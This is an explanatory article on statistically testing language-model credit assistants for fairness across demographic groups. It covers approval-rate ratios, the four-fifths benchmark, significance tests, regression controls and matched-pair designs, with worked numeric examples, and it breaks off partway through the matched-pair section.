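# Testing language-model credit assistants for fairness across demographic groups: the statistical tests and their limits

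## What a language-model credit assistant does and what a fairness test can ask

A language-model credit assistant uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to score loan applicants, recommend a decision or an interest rate, or write the reasons for a refusal. Lenders have used statistical scores for decades, and checks on whether those scores treat people fairly have developed alongside them. Language models are harder to check because they take in text as well as numbers, they learned from a huge body of writing that mostly has nothing to do with lending, and nobody can tell from their parameters why an applicant was approved.

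The law in the US and many other countries forbids lenders to discriminate against protected groups, which are defined by traits such as race, sex or age. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because they belong to a protected group, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. They disagree about how far US credit law prohibits disparate impact.

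### One application, from file to decision

A hypothetical applicant wants to borrow $240,000 to buy a $300,000 house, so the loan-to-value ratio is 80%. The debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, is 41%. The lender's file also contains a credit score, a name, an address, an employer, some bank statements and perhaps a letter explaining a gap in work.

Software turns part of that file into a prompt. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) audits four open models by prompting each to act as a mortgage underwriting assistant. The prompt lists nine denial reason codes, the standard categories US mortgage lenders use to report why they refused an application. It then gives eight facts: income, loan amount, the two ratios, the loan's purpose and type, the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area's, and the percentage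 of neighbourhood residents who belong to minorities. The model answers with a decision on one line and any reason codes on the other, and a short script extracts both.

Other designs get a number out. In a mortgage experiment by two Bank of England researchers, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, the model could answer only A for approve or B for deny. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. The researchers' code blocked every token except A and B and took whichever had the higher logit. The difference between the two measures confidence:

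M = logit(A) − logit(B)

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−M)) converts the margin M into a probability of approval, so M = 0.4 gives about 60%. Testers like M because it can change even when the decision doesn't. If changing the name lowers M from 0.4 to 0.1, the name had an effect even though the answer is still "approve".

A third design returns a risk score. *JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first uses ordinary code to compute warning signs, such as an instalment paid five or more days late. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, then answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the applicant's occupation is risky and whether the applicant will have difficulty repaying. The score is the product of the two probabilities. One test applicant was a 53-year-old labourer, a year into the job, who had paid 5 of 19 instalments late. Another was a 35-year-old state employee,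 13 years into the job, who had paid 1 of 34 late. Each had one warning sign, so a simple count rates them the same. Jev gave the labourer 0.52 for repayment difficulty and 0.36 for occupation, for a score of 0.187, and gave the state employee 0.20 and 0.05, for a score of 0.010. These scores only rank applicants, so 0.187 does not mean a 19% chance of default (failure to repay the loan as agreed).

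The lender still has to turn these outputs into a decision. Suppose a model puts the house buyer's chance of default at 11%. A lender with a threshold of 12% would approve the loan, a lender with a threshold of 10% would refuse it, and a more cautious lender might send every applicant between 8% and 14% to a loan officer. If the lender prices by risk, the score also affects the interest rate. A disparity in scores can therefore lead to a larger or smaller disparity in decisions, or to none, depending on the lender's threshold.

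### Three roles, and how common they are

The designs above all use the model as a direct scorer, meaning its output is the score or the decision. A model can instead read free-text documents and turn them into variables for a conventional scoring model. The survey *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025) describes one such system, which combines an applicant's financial data with personality traits extracted by GPT. A model can also advise the loan officer who makes the decision, by supplying a recommendation, a summary or a draft denial letter.

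The model's role determines what a tester has to test. For a direct scorer, the tester only needs to submit applications and record the outputs. For a reader, any bias is hidden in a variable that looks innocuous by the time it reaches the scoring model, so the tester has to run the whole chain. For an adviser, the tester has to examine the officers' decisions as well as the model's recommendations, since officers may follow the recommendations for some applicants and override them for others.

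Nobody seems to have published how many lenders use language models in each role, and most surveys group all AI together. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 54% of responding financial firms were piloting or had deployed AI in credit risk and underwriting, but that figure includes older techniques such as decision trees. Generative AI, which includes language models, had reached 75% of traditional institutions and 69% of fintechs in the same survey, but those figures cover use for any purpose.

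The most detailed evidence on credit scoring comes from Europe, and it suggests that banks do not generally use language models to score credit directly. The European Central Bank interviewed 13 banks between May and August 2025, ten of which used AI to score credit. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that none of them said they used generative AI for this, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the banks mainly used models built from decision trees, and warn against generalising from so small a sample. The interviews are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field, but Tripathy and Buckmann wrote in May 2026 that language models are not standard as standalone credit risk models.

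Language models are much more common in the work around a credit decision than in the decision itself. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, most often for tasks such as flagging suspicious activity and assisting customers. In 2026, direct scoring by a language model is probably rare at large banks, while reading and advising are probably more common, though no one has counted those uses. Very little public evidence covers smaller lenders and fintechs.

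Calling the assistant an "adviser" can understate its role. The ECB workshops found that AI supports a human decision in most credit scoring, but that banks often automate small retail loans. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked.

### How well language models predict default

The usual measure of how well a score ranks borrowers by risk is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

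Language models that have not been trained on the lender's own records do better than chance but worse than a conventional model trained on many past loans. Yang and colleagues measured this difference on loans from two consumer lenders, Home Credit and Lending Club, by training conventional models on increasing numbers of labelled loans (those with known outcomes). Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 twelve labelled examples in the prompt and had it judge 2,000 credit-card clients. AlMarri et al. (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested three small open models with no examples.

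| Source and data | Language model | AUC | Conventional model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Home Credit | Jev, no labels | 0.628 | Logistic regression, 1,000 labels | 0.640 |
| | | | Logistic regression, 3,000 labels | 0.673 |
| Yang and colleagues, Lending Club | Jev, no labels | 0.651 | Logistic regression, 1,000 labels | 0.629 |
| | | | Logistic regression, 3,000 labels | 0.653 |
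| Datta and Prahallad, credit cards | Claude Sonnet 5, 12 examples | 0.72 | Random forest, 24,000 labels | 0.79 |
| AlMarri et al., loan repayment | Gemma-2-9B, no labels | 0.67 | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.73 |

The rows come from different loans, so only comparisons within a row or a data set are valid. A lender entering a new market with no repayment history has a reason to consider a language model, but a bank with hundreds of thousands of old loans has little reason to, at least for the score itself.

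The gap seems to come mostly from missing data, not from language models themselves. In *VRLLM* (2026), Dou, Jain and colleagues at Visa trained a small language model on billions of payment records. It caught 38.3% of the target cases, against 37.5% for Visa's production model at the same false-alarm rate. Leading general-purpose models without that training caught none. The task was to classify payment transactions, however, not to predict loan default. Free text is another possible source of data. In *LendNova* (2026), a language model working from unstructured credit narratives had an AUC 3.63% below an industry baseline.

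When Datta and Prahallad added the random forest's predicted probability to Claude's prompt, Claude's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78. Adding Claude's answers to the forest's inputs did not improve the forest, presumably because both models used the same columns. On its own, Claude caught 47% of defaulters and the forest caught 37%, but Claude also flagged about 20% of clients, compared with 12% for the forest. Much of that difference comes from Claude's lower threshold for flagging clients, and differences in threshold confuse fairness comparisons between two systems in the same way.

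### How group membership gets in

Sometimes the prompt includes the applicant's demographic group. The credit-card data in that last experiment include sex, age and marital status, and the basic prompt passed every column to the model. Yang and colleagues left gender out of their files but kept age, and did not test their system for bias across protected groups.

Leaving the group out does not guarantee fairness, because the model may still use proxies, which are details such as a name or neighbourhood that are correlated with group membership and can stand in for it. Conventional models have this problem too, but a logistic regression can respond only to the columns its builder chose, and it learns how much weight to give a postcode from the lender's own repayment records. A language model responds to whatever is in the prompt, and it brings associations from general text, where first names,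 cities and occupations appear alongside all sorts of claims about people. Yang and colleagues' design multiplies every applicant's score by a judgement on occupation, which is correlated with sex and ethnicity almost everywhere.

Tripathy and Buckmann traced such a signal inside a model. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched on every financial detail and differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Then they compared the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it holds at each layer, just before it answered. In Gemma-3, a 48-layer open model from Google, the average difference between the two versions grew from zero to a distance of about 1,200 by the late layers. The approvals still came out equal. But when the researchers amplified that difference and added it back in at the middle layers, they could reverse nearly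 all the decisions in one direction. The model had registered the name, and its later processing had kept the name from affecting the answer.

### The public mortgage records

Most published audits use applications built from HMDA data, the public records of US mortgage applications and outcomes that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders reported about 10 million applications for 2023. Each record describes the loan and lists the applicant's income, race and sex, the neighbourhood, the lender's decision and, for denials, the reason codes. Agarwal and colleagues quote 2023 denial rates for ordinary home-purchase loans of 16.6% for Black applicants, 12.0% for Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% for Asian applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants.

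The public version omits credit scores, which is a serious limitation. Regulators and a few researchers can see the confidential version, which includes them. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of the confidential records in which racial gaps persist after accounting for credit score, income and the two ratios. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, cite two studies of those records which found that applicants' observable characteristics explain most of the gap in approvals. Both findings can be true, because explaining most of the gap still leaves part of it unexplained, but nobody can tell how large that part is from the public version alone.

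The file also has no names, and it stops at the lending decision, so it doesn't record who later defaulted. Auditors handle these gaps in different ways. Bowen and colleagues experimentally assigned credit scores to real applications. Separately, they matched approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, to get real scores and repayment data. The matched data cover only people who got a loan. Agarwal and colleagues left the credit score out of the prompt. HMDA covers only mortgages. US credit cards, car loans and personal loans have no comparable public file, which probably explains why audits of them are so scarce.

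### Four questions inside "is it fair?"

One test checks whether an applicant's file gets the same answer when the tester changes only the signal of the applicant's group. This test comes closest to the idea of disparate treatment. The tester must account for randomness, because many language models can answer an identical prompt differently on two runs. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model always output its most likely next token.

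To check whether groups get similar outcomes, the tester compares the groups' approval rates, interest rates or average scores among actual applicants, without adjusting for differences in income and debt. A disparate impact inquiry starts with this comparison, but a gap alone does not show that the practice is unjustified.

We can test whether the model's scores are equally accurate for each group. If the model gives a set of applicants an 8% risk of default, about 8% of them should default, whichever group they belong to. This agreement between predicted and observed default rates within each group is called calibration. To check it, we need repayment records, and we must first convert any score that only ranks people, like the product of Jev's two answers, into a probability.

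A fairness test can check whether the stated reasons for a denial are sound. Each reason should name something that is in the file and that drove the decision. Language models can easily fail the first requirement. The prompt in the HMDA audit offered "credit history" and "employment history" among its nine codes but contained no information about either, so a model that picked one had no evidence for it. Passing on reasons that another system has computed is easier. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), language models translating a conventional model's explanation kept its ranking of factors perfectly whenever their output had the required format.

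The answers can easily differ. A lender might approve 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 600 of 1,000 from group B. If swapping the names on all 2,000 files changes no decision, the lender passes on the first question. But the approval-rate ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's, is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, a large gap in outcomes. If 8% of group A but only 5% of group B default among borrowers the model gave an 8% chance of default, the scores overstate group B's risk, and swapping names would not reveal this. The denial letters could be accurate or wrong in either case.

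### Chance, and how much a test can see

All of these comparisons use samples, so their results vary from one sample to the next. In one test, for example, an assistant might approve 80% of 500 applicants from one group and 75% of 500 from another.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance if the true rates were equal. Here it is about 0.06, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so analysts would usually report the gap as "not statistically significant". This does not mean that the gap is zero or that there is a 6% chance that the system is fair. A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from −0.2 to 10.2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of ten points.

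Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when the disparity is real. With 500 people in each group and a true gap of five points, the power is a little under one half, so even a correctly run test would miss the gap more often than not. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, takes about 1,100 people in each group. With 500, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect, called its detection floor, is between seven and eight points.

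The same problem affects the performance figures. Yang and colleagues call two methods "on par" when the 95% interval for the difference between them contains zero. On the Home Credit loans, logistic regression with 1,000 labels led Jev by 0.012 in AUC, with an interval from −0.004 to +0.028. That result is consistent with a tie, but it is also about as consistent with a lead of 0.028 as with a deficit of 0.004. The wording matters little in a paper on prediction, but in a fairness audit, readers can mistake "no significant difference" from a small sample for evidence that the assistant is fair.

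## Comparing approval rates and scores between groups

A tester can compare outcomes between groups using only the assistant's output for each applicant and that applicant's group. Outside the mortgage market, US lenders generally can't ask for an applicant's race, so testers have to infer it, which adds errors.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose an assistant approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from the reference group and 192 of 400 applicants from another group. The approval rates are p_R = 60% and p_G = 48%, and there are two obvious ways to compare them:

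approval-rate ratio = p_G / p_R = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

difference in rates = p_R − p_G = 60% − 48% = 12 percentage points

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe the ratio as the most common measure of fairness in algorithmic lending. But it looks very different if the tester counts denials instead of approvals. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used the confidential HMDA data to study 4.1 million applications for standard 30-year home-purchase loans in 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 5.3% of non-Hispanic white applicants and 13.7% of Black applicants. If we count everyone else as approved, the approval-rate ratio is 0.91, which sounds close to equal, but Black applicants were 2.6 times as likely to be denied. An audit should therefore report the underlying rates as well as a ratio.

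The approval rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. Some people withdraw or never finish the paperwork. If an assistant requests more documents from one group and more people in that group give up, a tester who counts only approvals and denials will miss the problem.

When the assistant returns a score, the tester can compare average scores before anyone has turned them into decisions. The standardized mean difference divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread of scores within a group:

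d = (mean_G − mean_R) / s

s² = [(n_G − 1)s_G² + (n_R − 1)s_R²] / (n_G + n_R − 2)

Here n_G and n_R are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and s_G and s_R are the standard deviations of their scores. If the reference group averages 700, the other group averages 685 and the standard deviation is 50 in both, d = −15/50 = −0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so a tester can compare a gap in the logit margin M with a gap on a scale from 0 to 100.

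A value of d near zero only means that the averages are close. Suppose both groups average 700, but the standard deviation is 50 in the reference group and 70 in the other, and the scores follow a bell curve. With a cut-off of 650, the lender approves 84% of the reference group and 76% of the other group. With a cut-off of 750, it approves 16% of the reference group and 24% of the other, so the reference group is now at a disadvantage. The tester should therefore compare the whole distribution of scores in each group.

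The natural way to compare interest rates between groups is to take the difference in average rates, in basis points. Across a broader set of mortgages, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that Black borrowers paid about 18 basis points more than non-Hispanic white borrowers, who paid 4.4% on average. The ratio of the two rates is only 1.04, but the difference adds about 4.9% to the interest paid over a 30-year loan.

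### The four-fifths benchmark

A ratio of 0.80 gets special attention because of a US rule of thumb about hiring. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the text in force in 2024 (EEOC, 2024), the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then justify the test, usually by showing that it predicts job performance. The lender in the example has a ratio of exactly 0.80. If it had approved 191 people instead of 192, the ratio would be 0.796 and the lender would fail.

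The agencies chose a ratio over a significance test because, as the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* explains, even a large real difference often isn't statistically significant in a small sample. They also allowed exceptions in both directions. In one example, an employer's rule against arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The ratio of selection rates is 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected and the sample is large. Conversely, they would generally ignore a ratio below 0.80 if hiring one different person would give the other group the lower selection rate.

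The first exception matters a lot for mortgages because lenders approve most applicants. If a lender denies 5.3% of white applicants, it could deny another group at four times that rate and still pass, because the group's approval-rate ratio falls below 0.80 only when its denial rate exceeds 24%.

*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) points out that the four-fifths threshold has never been a legal rule, even in employment. The Supreme Court has called it only a rule of thumb, and appeals courts have declined to treat it as decisive. A ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

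The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's regulations on validating employment tests are unlawful, though its opinion does not have the force of law. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The disparate impact provisions in the employment statute itself would remain.

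The four-fifths benchmark has even weaker standing in lending, because the guidelines cover only employment and exclude age discrimination, which credit law does address. Raghavan and Kim note that vendors who build models for consumer finance still sometimes cite it as a measure of legal compliance. A lender can reasonably use a ratio of 0.80 to decide which gaps to investigate first, but it shouldn't assume that a ratio of 0.81 means it has complied with the law.

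### The size of a gap and the evidence for it

The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants. The usual remedy is the two-proportion test, which divides the difference in rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p_R − p_G) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_R + 1/n_G)]

Here p is the approval rate of the two groups combined. In the example, p = 792/1,400 = 56.6%, the denominator is 2.9 percentage points, and z = 12/2.9, or about 4.1. Values of z above 1.96 or below −1.96 are significant at the conventional 5% level.

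Here is that lender, A, next to two others:

| Lender | Reference group approved | Other group approved | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 of 1,000 | 192 of 400 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.90 | 4.1 |
| B | 30 of 50 | 12 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.50 to 1.28 | 1.0 |
| C | 60,000 of 100,000 | 59,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 4.6 |

Lenders A and B both have a ratio of 0.80, but only A's data give good evidence of a gap. B might approve the second group at half the rate of the first, or at a higher rate than the first. One more approval in the second group would raise B's ratio to 0.87.

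Lender C has the highest z of the three but by far the smallest gap. A large z means that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap can still be small. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the test can detect a difference of one percentage point with near certainty. C's one-point gap is a twelfth of the gap at A, but it still means 1,000 fewer approvals, so C might want to find the cause.

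According to Raghavan and Kim, courts in employment cases consider both the size of a disparity and its statistical significance, without a fixed formula. Testers of language models have particular reason to consider both, because they can often generate enough artificial applications to make almost any nonzero gap significant. An audit should therefore report the rates, the gap and its interval rather than rely on z alone.

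### How the threshold changes the answer

The same scores can pass or fail the four-fifths benchmark depending on where the lender sets its cut-off. In the earlier example with averages of 700 and 685 and a standard deviation of 50, the lender could choose any of these (again assuming bell curves):

| Cut-off | Reference group approved | Other group approved | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
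| 625 | 93.3% | 88.5% | 4.8 points | 0.95 |
| 700 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 points | 0.76 |
| 750 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 6.2 points | 0.61 |

As the lender gets stricter, the ratio of approval rates keeps falling, while the difference between them rises and then shrinks, so the two measures can rank policies differently. Raghavan and Kim give a more extreme example from hiring. An employer who selects 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule. An employer who selects 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, even though the gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point. It isn't obvious that the first employer does more harm.

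Raghavan and Kim also warn that someone could choose a cut-off because it equalizes selection rates, even though the ranking strongly favours one group. That ranking may still matter later, for example when a lender uses the same scores to set interest rates or credit limits.

The tester should therefore calculate the gap at every cut-off the lender might plausibly use. If the tester can see the logits, this is possible even when the assistant only answers "approve" or "deny". Choosing the more likely answer is the same as using a cut-off of M = 0, and the tester can recalculate the gap at other values.

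None of these measures works well on free text. If the assistant drafts a summary of the applicant, there is no approval to count until someone acts on the summary.

### Adding controls

A gap in approval rates may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. To check this, the tester can compare applicants who present similar risks. Suppose lender A's applicants fall into two risk classes:

| Risk class | Reference group approved | Other group approved |
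|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 525 of 700 (75%) | 138 of 184 (75%) |
| Higher risk | 75 of 300 (25%) | 54 of 216 (25%) |
| Everyone | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 192 of 400 (48%) |

Within each class, the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The whole 12-point gap arises because 70% of the reference group is in the lower-risk class, compared with 46% of the other group.

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, turn both comparisons into formal tests. They use the term "statistical parity" for equal approval rates overall and "conditional statistical parity" for equal approval rates within each risk class. For each class, the tester works out how many approvals and denials each group would have if group membership made no difference, and then calculates:

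F = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum runs over approvals and denials for both groups in every class. If the model is fair in the chosen sense, F follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. If everyone is in a single class, F equals z², which is 16.7 for lender A, far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. If applicants are split into the two risk classes, F is exactly zero. The same method can test whether the two groups have equal error rates among people who repaid and among people who defaulted, but this requires repayment data.

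Hurlin and colleagues tried their tests on a public data set of 1,000 German loans, 310 to women and 690 to men. They trained six conventional scoring models with and without gender as an input. Most of the tests rejected fairness when gender was included, but most did not when it was removed. A neural network trained without gender still failed both parity tests, with p-values of about 0.01, presumably because it could partly reconstruct gender from the other columns.

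They also trained a second version of their decision tree, changing only the range of settings that the training software could try. With gender left out of the inputs, the original tree passed and the new one failed nearly every test, although a lender could reasonably have used either. To find the cause, they set one variable at a time to the same value for every applicant and repeated the test. Treating every applicant as having no telephone raised the p-value for statistical parity from 0.02 to 0.52. The telephone variable was weakly related to gender and to default, so a tester who looked only at simple correlations could easily have missed it.

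With 310 women, 690 men and a model that approves about 70% of applicants, a test can reliably detect only gaps in approval rates of about nine percentage points or more. The models that passed, which Hurlin and colleagues describe as fair, could still have smaller gaps. Running six tests on each of six models also makes one or two false alarms likely, unless the tester corrects for the number of comparisons.

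The German data show another problem with demanding equal approval rates. In this sample, 35.2% of the women defaulted, compared with 27.7% of the men. A model that predicted every default correctly and approved everyone else would approve 64.8% of the women and 72.3% of the men. It would pass the four-fifths benchmark, with a ratio of 0.90, but fail the test of statistical parity, with z at about 2.4.

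### Regression and the variables it leaves out

Risk classes become unwieldy when there are many variables, so testers usually turn to regression. A simple version is:

denied = a + b × group + c₁ × credit score + c₂ × debt-to-income + c₃ × loan-to-value + error

The variable "denied" is 1 for a denial and 0 otherwise, and "group" is 1 for members of the protected group. The coefficient b is the difference in denial rates between members of the protected group and other applicants with the same values on the other variables.

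Lewis-Faupel and Tenev ran regressions like this on their home-purchase applications. The table gives each group's denial rate minus that of non-Hispanic white applicants, in percentage points:

| Controls | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Credit score and the two ratios, as straight lines | 4.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| The same variables, in narrow bands | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
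| Every combination of the bands | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Every combination, plus the lender | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The three financial variables account for more than half of the gap for Black applicants but less than a quarter of the gap for Asian applicants. The estimates also depend on the form of the controls. Denials jump when the debt-to-income ratio passes 50%, which a linear control can't capture. Replacing linear controls with bands cut the estimate for Black applicants by a third and raised the estimate for Hispanic applicants. Bands are the safer choice for testing a language model, because it may also respond to a variable in jumps.

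The remaining 2.7 points could still come from something that lenders saw and the regression left out. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a simple linear model, its size is:

bias = (effect of the missing variable on denials) × (difference in that variable between otherwise similar members of the two groups)

Suppose that having no cash savings raises the chance of denial by 10 percentage points, and that among applicants with the same credit score and ratios, 30% of the protected group and 10% of the other group have no savings. Leaving savings out of the comparison then adds 10 × 0.20 = 2 percentage points to the estimated gap, even if the lender ignores group membership. If the protected group is stronger on the missing variable, leaving it out can instead hide a gap.

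Lewis-Faupel and Tenev estimated how strong a missing variable would have to be to explain away their results. For the denial gap between Black and white applicants, a variable as closely related to both race and denials as the credit score would not be enough, but one twice as strong would be. The gap in interest rates was much easier to explain away, and a variable as strong as the credit score could eliminate it for Black borrowers. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev don't present either gap as a measure of discrimination.

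### Controls that hide a disparity

Controlling for every available variable can hide the disparity that the test is meant to find.

Suppose lender A's two risk classes came from the assistant itself, which read each applicant's letter and labelled it "lower risk" or "higher risk". If the assistant marks people down for a writing style that is more common in one group, the labels already contain the disparity. Approval rates within each class would still be 75% and 25% for both groups, and F would still be zero, just as when the classes reflect real differences in risk. To tell the two cases apart, the tester has to know where the classes came from and whether they predict repayment.

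Geography causes a subtler version of this problem. Some mortgage lenders adjust their rates by location and others charge the same rates nationwide, but the HMDA data do not show which do. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev left location out of their main regressions because borrowers of different races tend to live in different places and use different lenders. Controlling for location could therefore absorb part of a racial gap even among lenders who never price by location.

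In the extreme case, the tester controls for every input of a model that never sees the applicant's group. The model's decision is then f(X), where X is everything in the file, and two applicants with the same X get the same decision regardless of group. Once the regression has fully accounted for X, group membership explains nothing more, so b = 0. The tester could have known this from the model's design, without collecting any data. The same result holds for a language model whose answers are partly random, if f(X) is the probability of approval.

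If the regression includes the neighbourhood, b is zero even for an openly abusive model that refuses everyone from a list of neighbourhoods where 90% of residents are Black. Coots and colleagues point out more generally that such an audit would correctly find no direct effect of race or gender, but that a model that uses neither can still misestimate the risk of particular groups, as they found in their own audit of a fintech lender.

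A tester who finds a small group effect in this situation should first suspect a flaw in the regression. If f has jumps or depends on combinations of variables, linear controls will not reproduce it, and the group coefficient may include some of the resulting error.

A language-model credit assistant's inputs include every word of the prompt. A regression on income, credit score and the two ratios leaves out the letters, the employer's name and the rest of the text. Any remaining group effect could come from legitimate information in that text, such as a new job, or from a proxy, such as the applicant's name. Controlling for the name would remove the proxy's effect from the estimated group effect, so the regression would no longer show it.

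The tester has to defend each control individually, usually by arguing that the variable helps to predict repayment. This defence fits US law as Coots and colleagues describe it, because creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as justifying a disparity in lending outcomes. A sensible report gives the gap with no controls, with a short list of well-supported ones, and with the full list. A gap that disappears only when the tester adds the neighbourhood or the assistant's own summary as a control needs further investigation.

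### Groups within groups

An assistant can approve men and women at the same overall rate, and Black and white applicants at the same overall rate, but still approve some combinations of sex and race at different rates. Suppose each of the four groups has 250 applicants, and the assistant approves 70% of white men and of Black women, but 50% of white women and of Black men. The approval rate is then 60% for each sex and each race, so both ratios are 1.00. But the ratio of white women's approval rate to white men's is 0.71, with a z of about 4.6.

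The EEOC's guidance did not require employers to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex. The agency reasoned that a neutral test with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. That may have been reasonable for a written exam in 1978, but nobody has shown that it holds for language models, which can respond to combinations of details in a file.

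The practical difficulty is that the numbers shrink quickly. If 10% of a lender's 2,000 applicants belong to a minority, half of those are women and a third of the women are over 60, only about 33 people are left. With a reference group of 1,000 applicants and an approval rate of around 60%, the approximate detection floors (at 80% power) are:

| Members of the smaller group | Detection floor |
|---|---|
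| 400 | 8 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 33 | 24 points |
| 25 | 28 points |

A ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of 12 points here, and the tester needs about 150 people in the smaller group to detect that gap reliably. With 25 people, the test is likely to detect a gap only if the group's approval rate is little more than half the reference rate or lower. The formula for z is also unreliable in samples this small, so the tester should use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly.

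Even national data can give imprecise estimates for small groups. In Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's 4.1 million applications, the estimated denial gap with all controls is 2.7 points for Black applicants, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.1. For Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants, it is 2.5 points with a standard error of 0.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 3.5. A single lender would have far fewer applicants from that group.

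When a sample is small, lenders can pool several years of applications, as the EEOC's guidelines suggest, if the assistant and its prompt have not changed over that period. Running the same 25 files through the assistant 100 times gives a precise estimate of how it treats those 25 people, but it does not add applicants to the sample, and the next 25 may have quite different finances.

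## Matched-pair tests: changing only the applicant's group

A tester who controls the assistant's input can submit the same application twice, changing only the signal of the applicant's group. If the model approves the version from a white applicant and refuses the version from a Black applicant, income and debt can't explain the difference. When a tester compares groups of real applicants instead, someone can always argue that the groups differ in other ways.

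### From job applications to loan files

The design comes from labour economics. Researchers answered job advertisements with made-up résumés, varying only the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that résumés with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so these studies had to compare averages across many employers. A language model reached through a programming interface does not see earlier requests when it handles a new one, so a tester can give it both versions of one file. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) does this for hiring, with 24,024 Black–white pairs of résumés for 6,006 real job postings.

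For a credit assistant, the tester has to:

1. Collect base applications, real or simulated, that resemble the lender's own.
2. Choose a signal, such as a line stating the applicant's race, a name, a university or a neighbourhood. (Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 pairs that differ by neighbourhood.)
3. Write versions of each application that are identical apart from the signal.
4. Submit each version as a separate request with the same settings.
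5. Record every answer, including refusals.
6. Compare the answers within each pair.

Let Y(B) be the decision on a file when the signal indicates a Black applicant and Y(W) the decision when it indicates a white one, with 1 for approval and 0 for denial. The effect of the signal on that file is:

effect = Y(B) − Y(W)

In a matched-pair test, the tester observes the model's answers to the same application under both groups, whereas with real applicants we observe only one. Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, point out that if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the difference between the two answers is the causal effect of changing the group. The tester needs statistics only if the answers vary between runs, or to generalize from the tested files to others.

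However, the measured effect applies only to the one signal, model and prompt tested. It excludes disparities that arise because groups differ in income or debt, or because the model infers race from details that both versions share. Bowen and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as disparate treatment that results from disclosing race.

The design also helps when a group has few applicants. A lender with 33 minority women over 60 can't learn much from their approval rate, but a tester can label all 2,000 of the lender's files as belonging to minority women over 60. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* crosses race with sex in this way. Such a test shows how the model responds to the label, but not how it treats those 33 women, whose files may differ from everyone else's.

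### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| | Approved as white | Denied as white |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as Black | 770 | 30 |
| Denied as Black | 60 | 140 |

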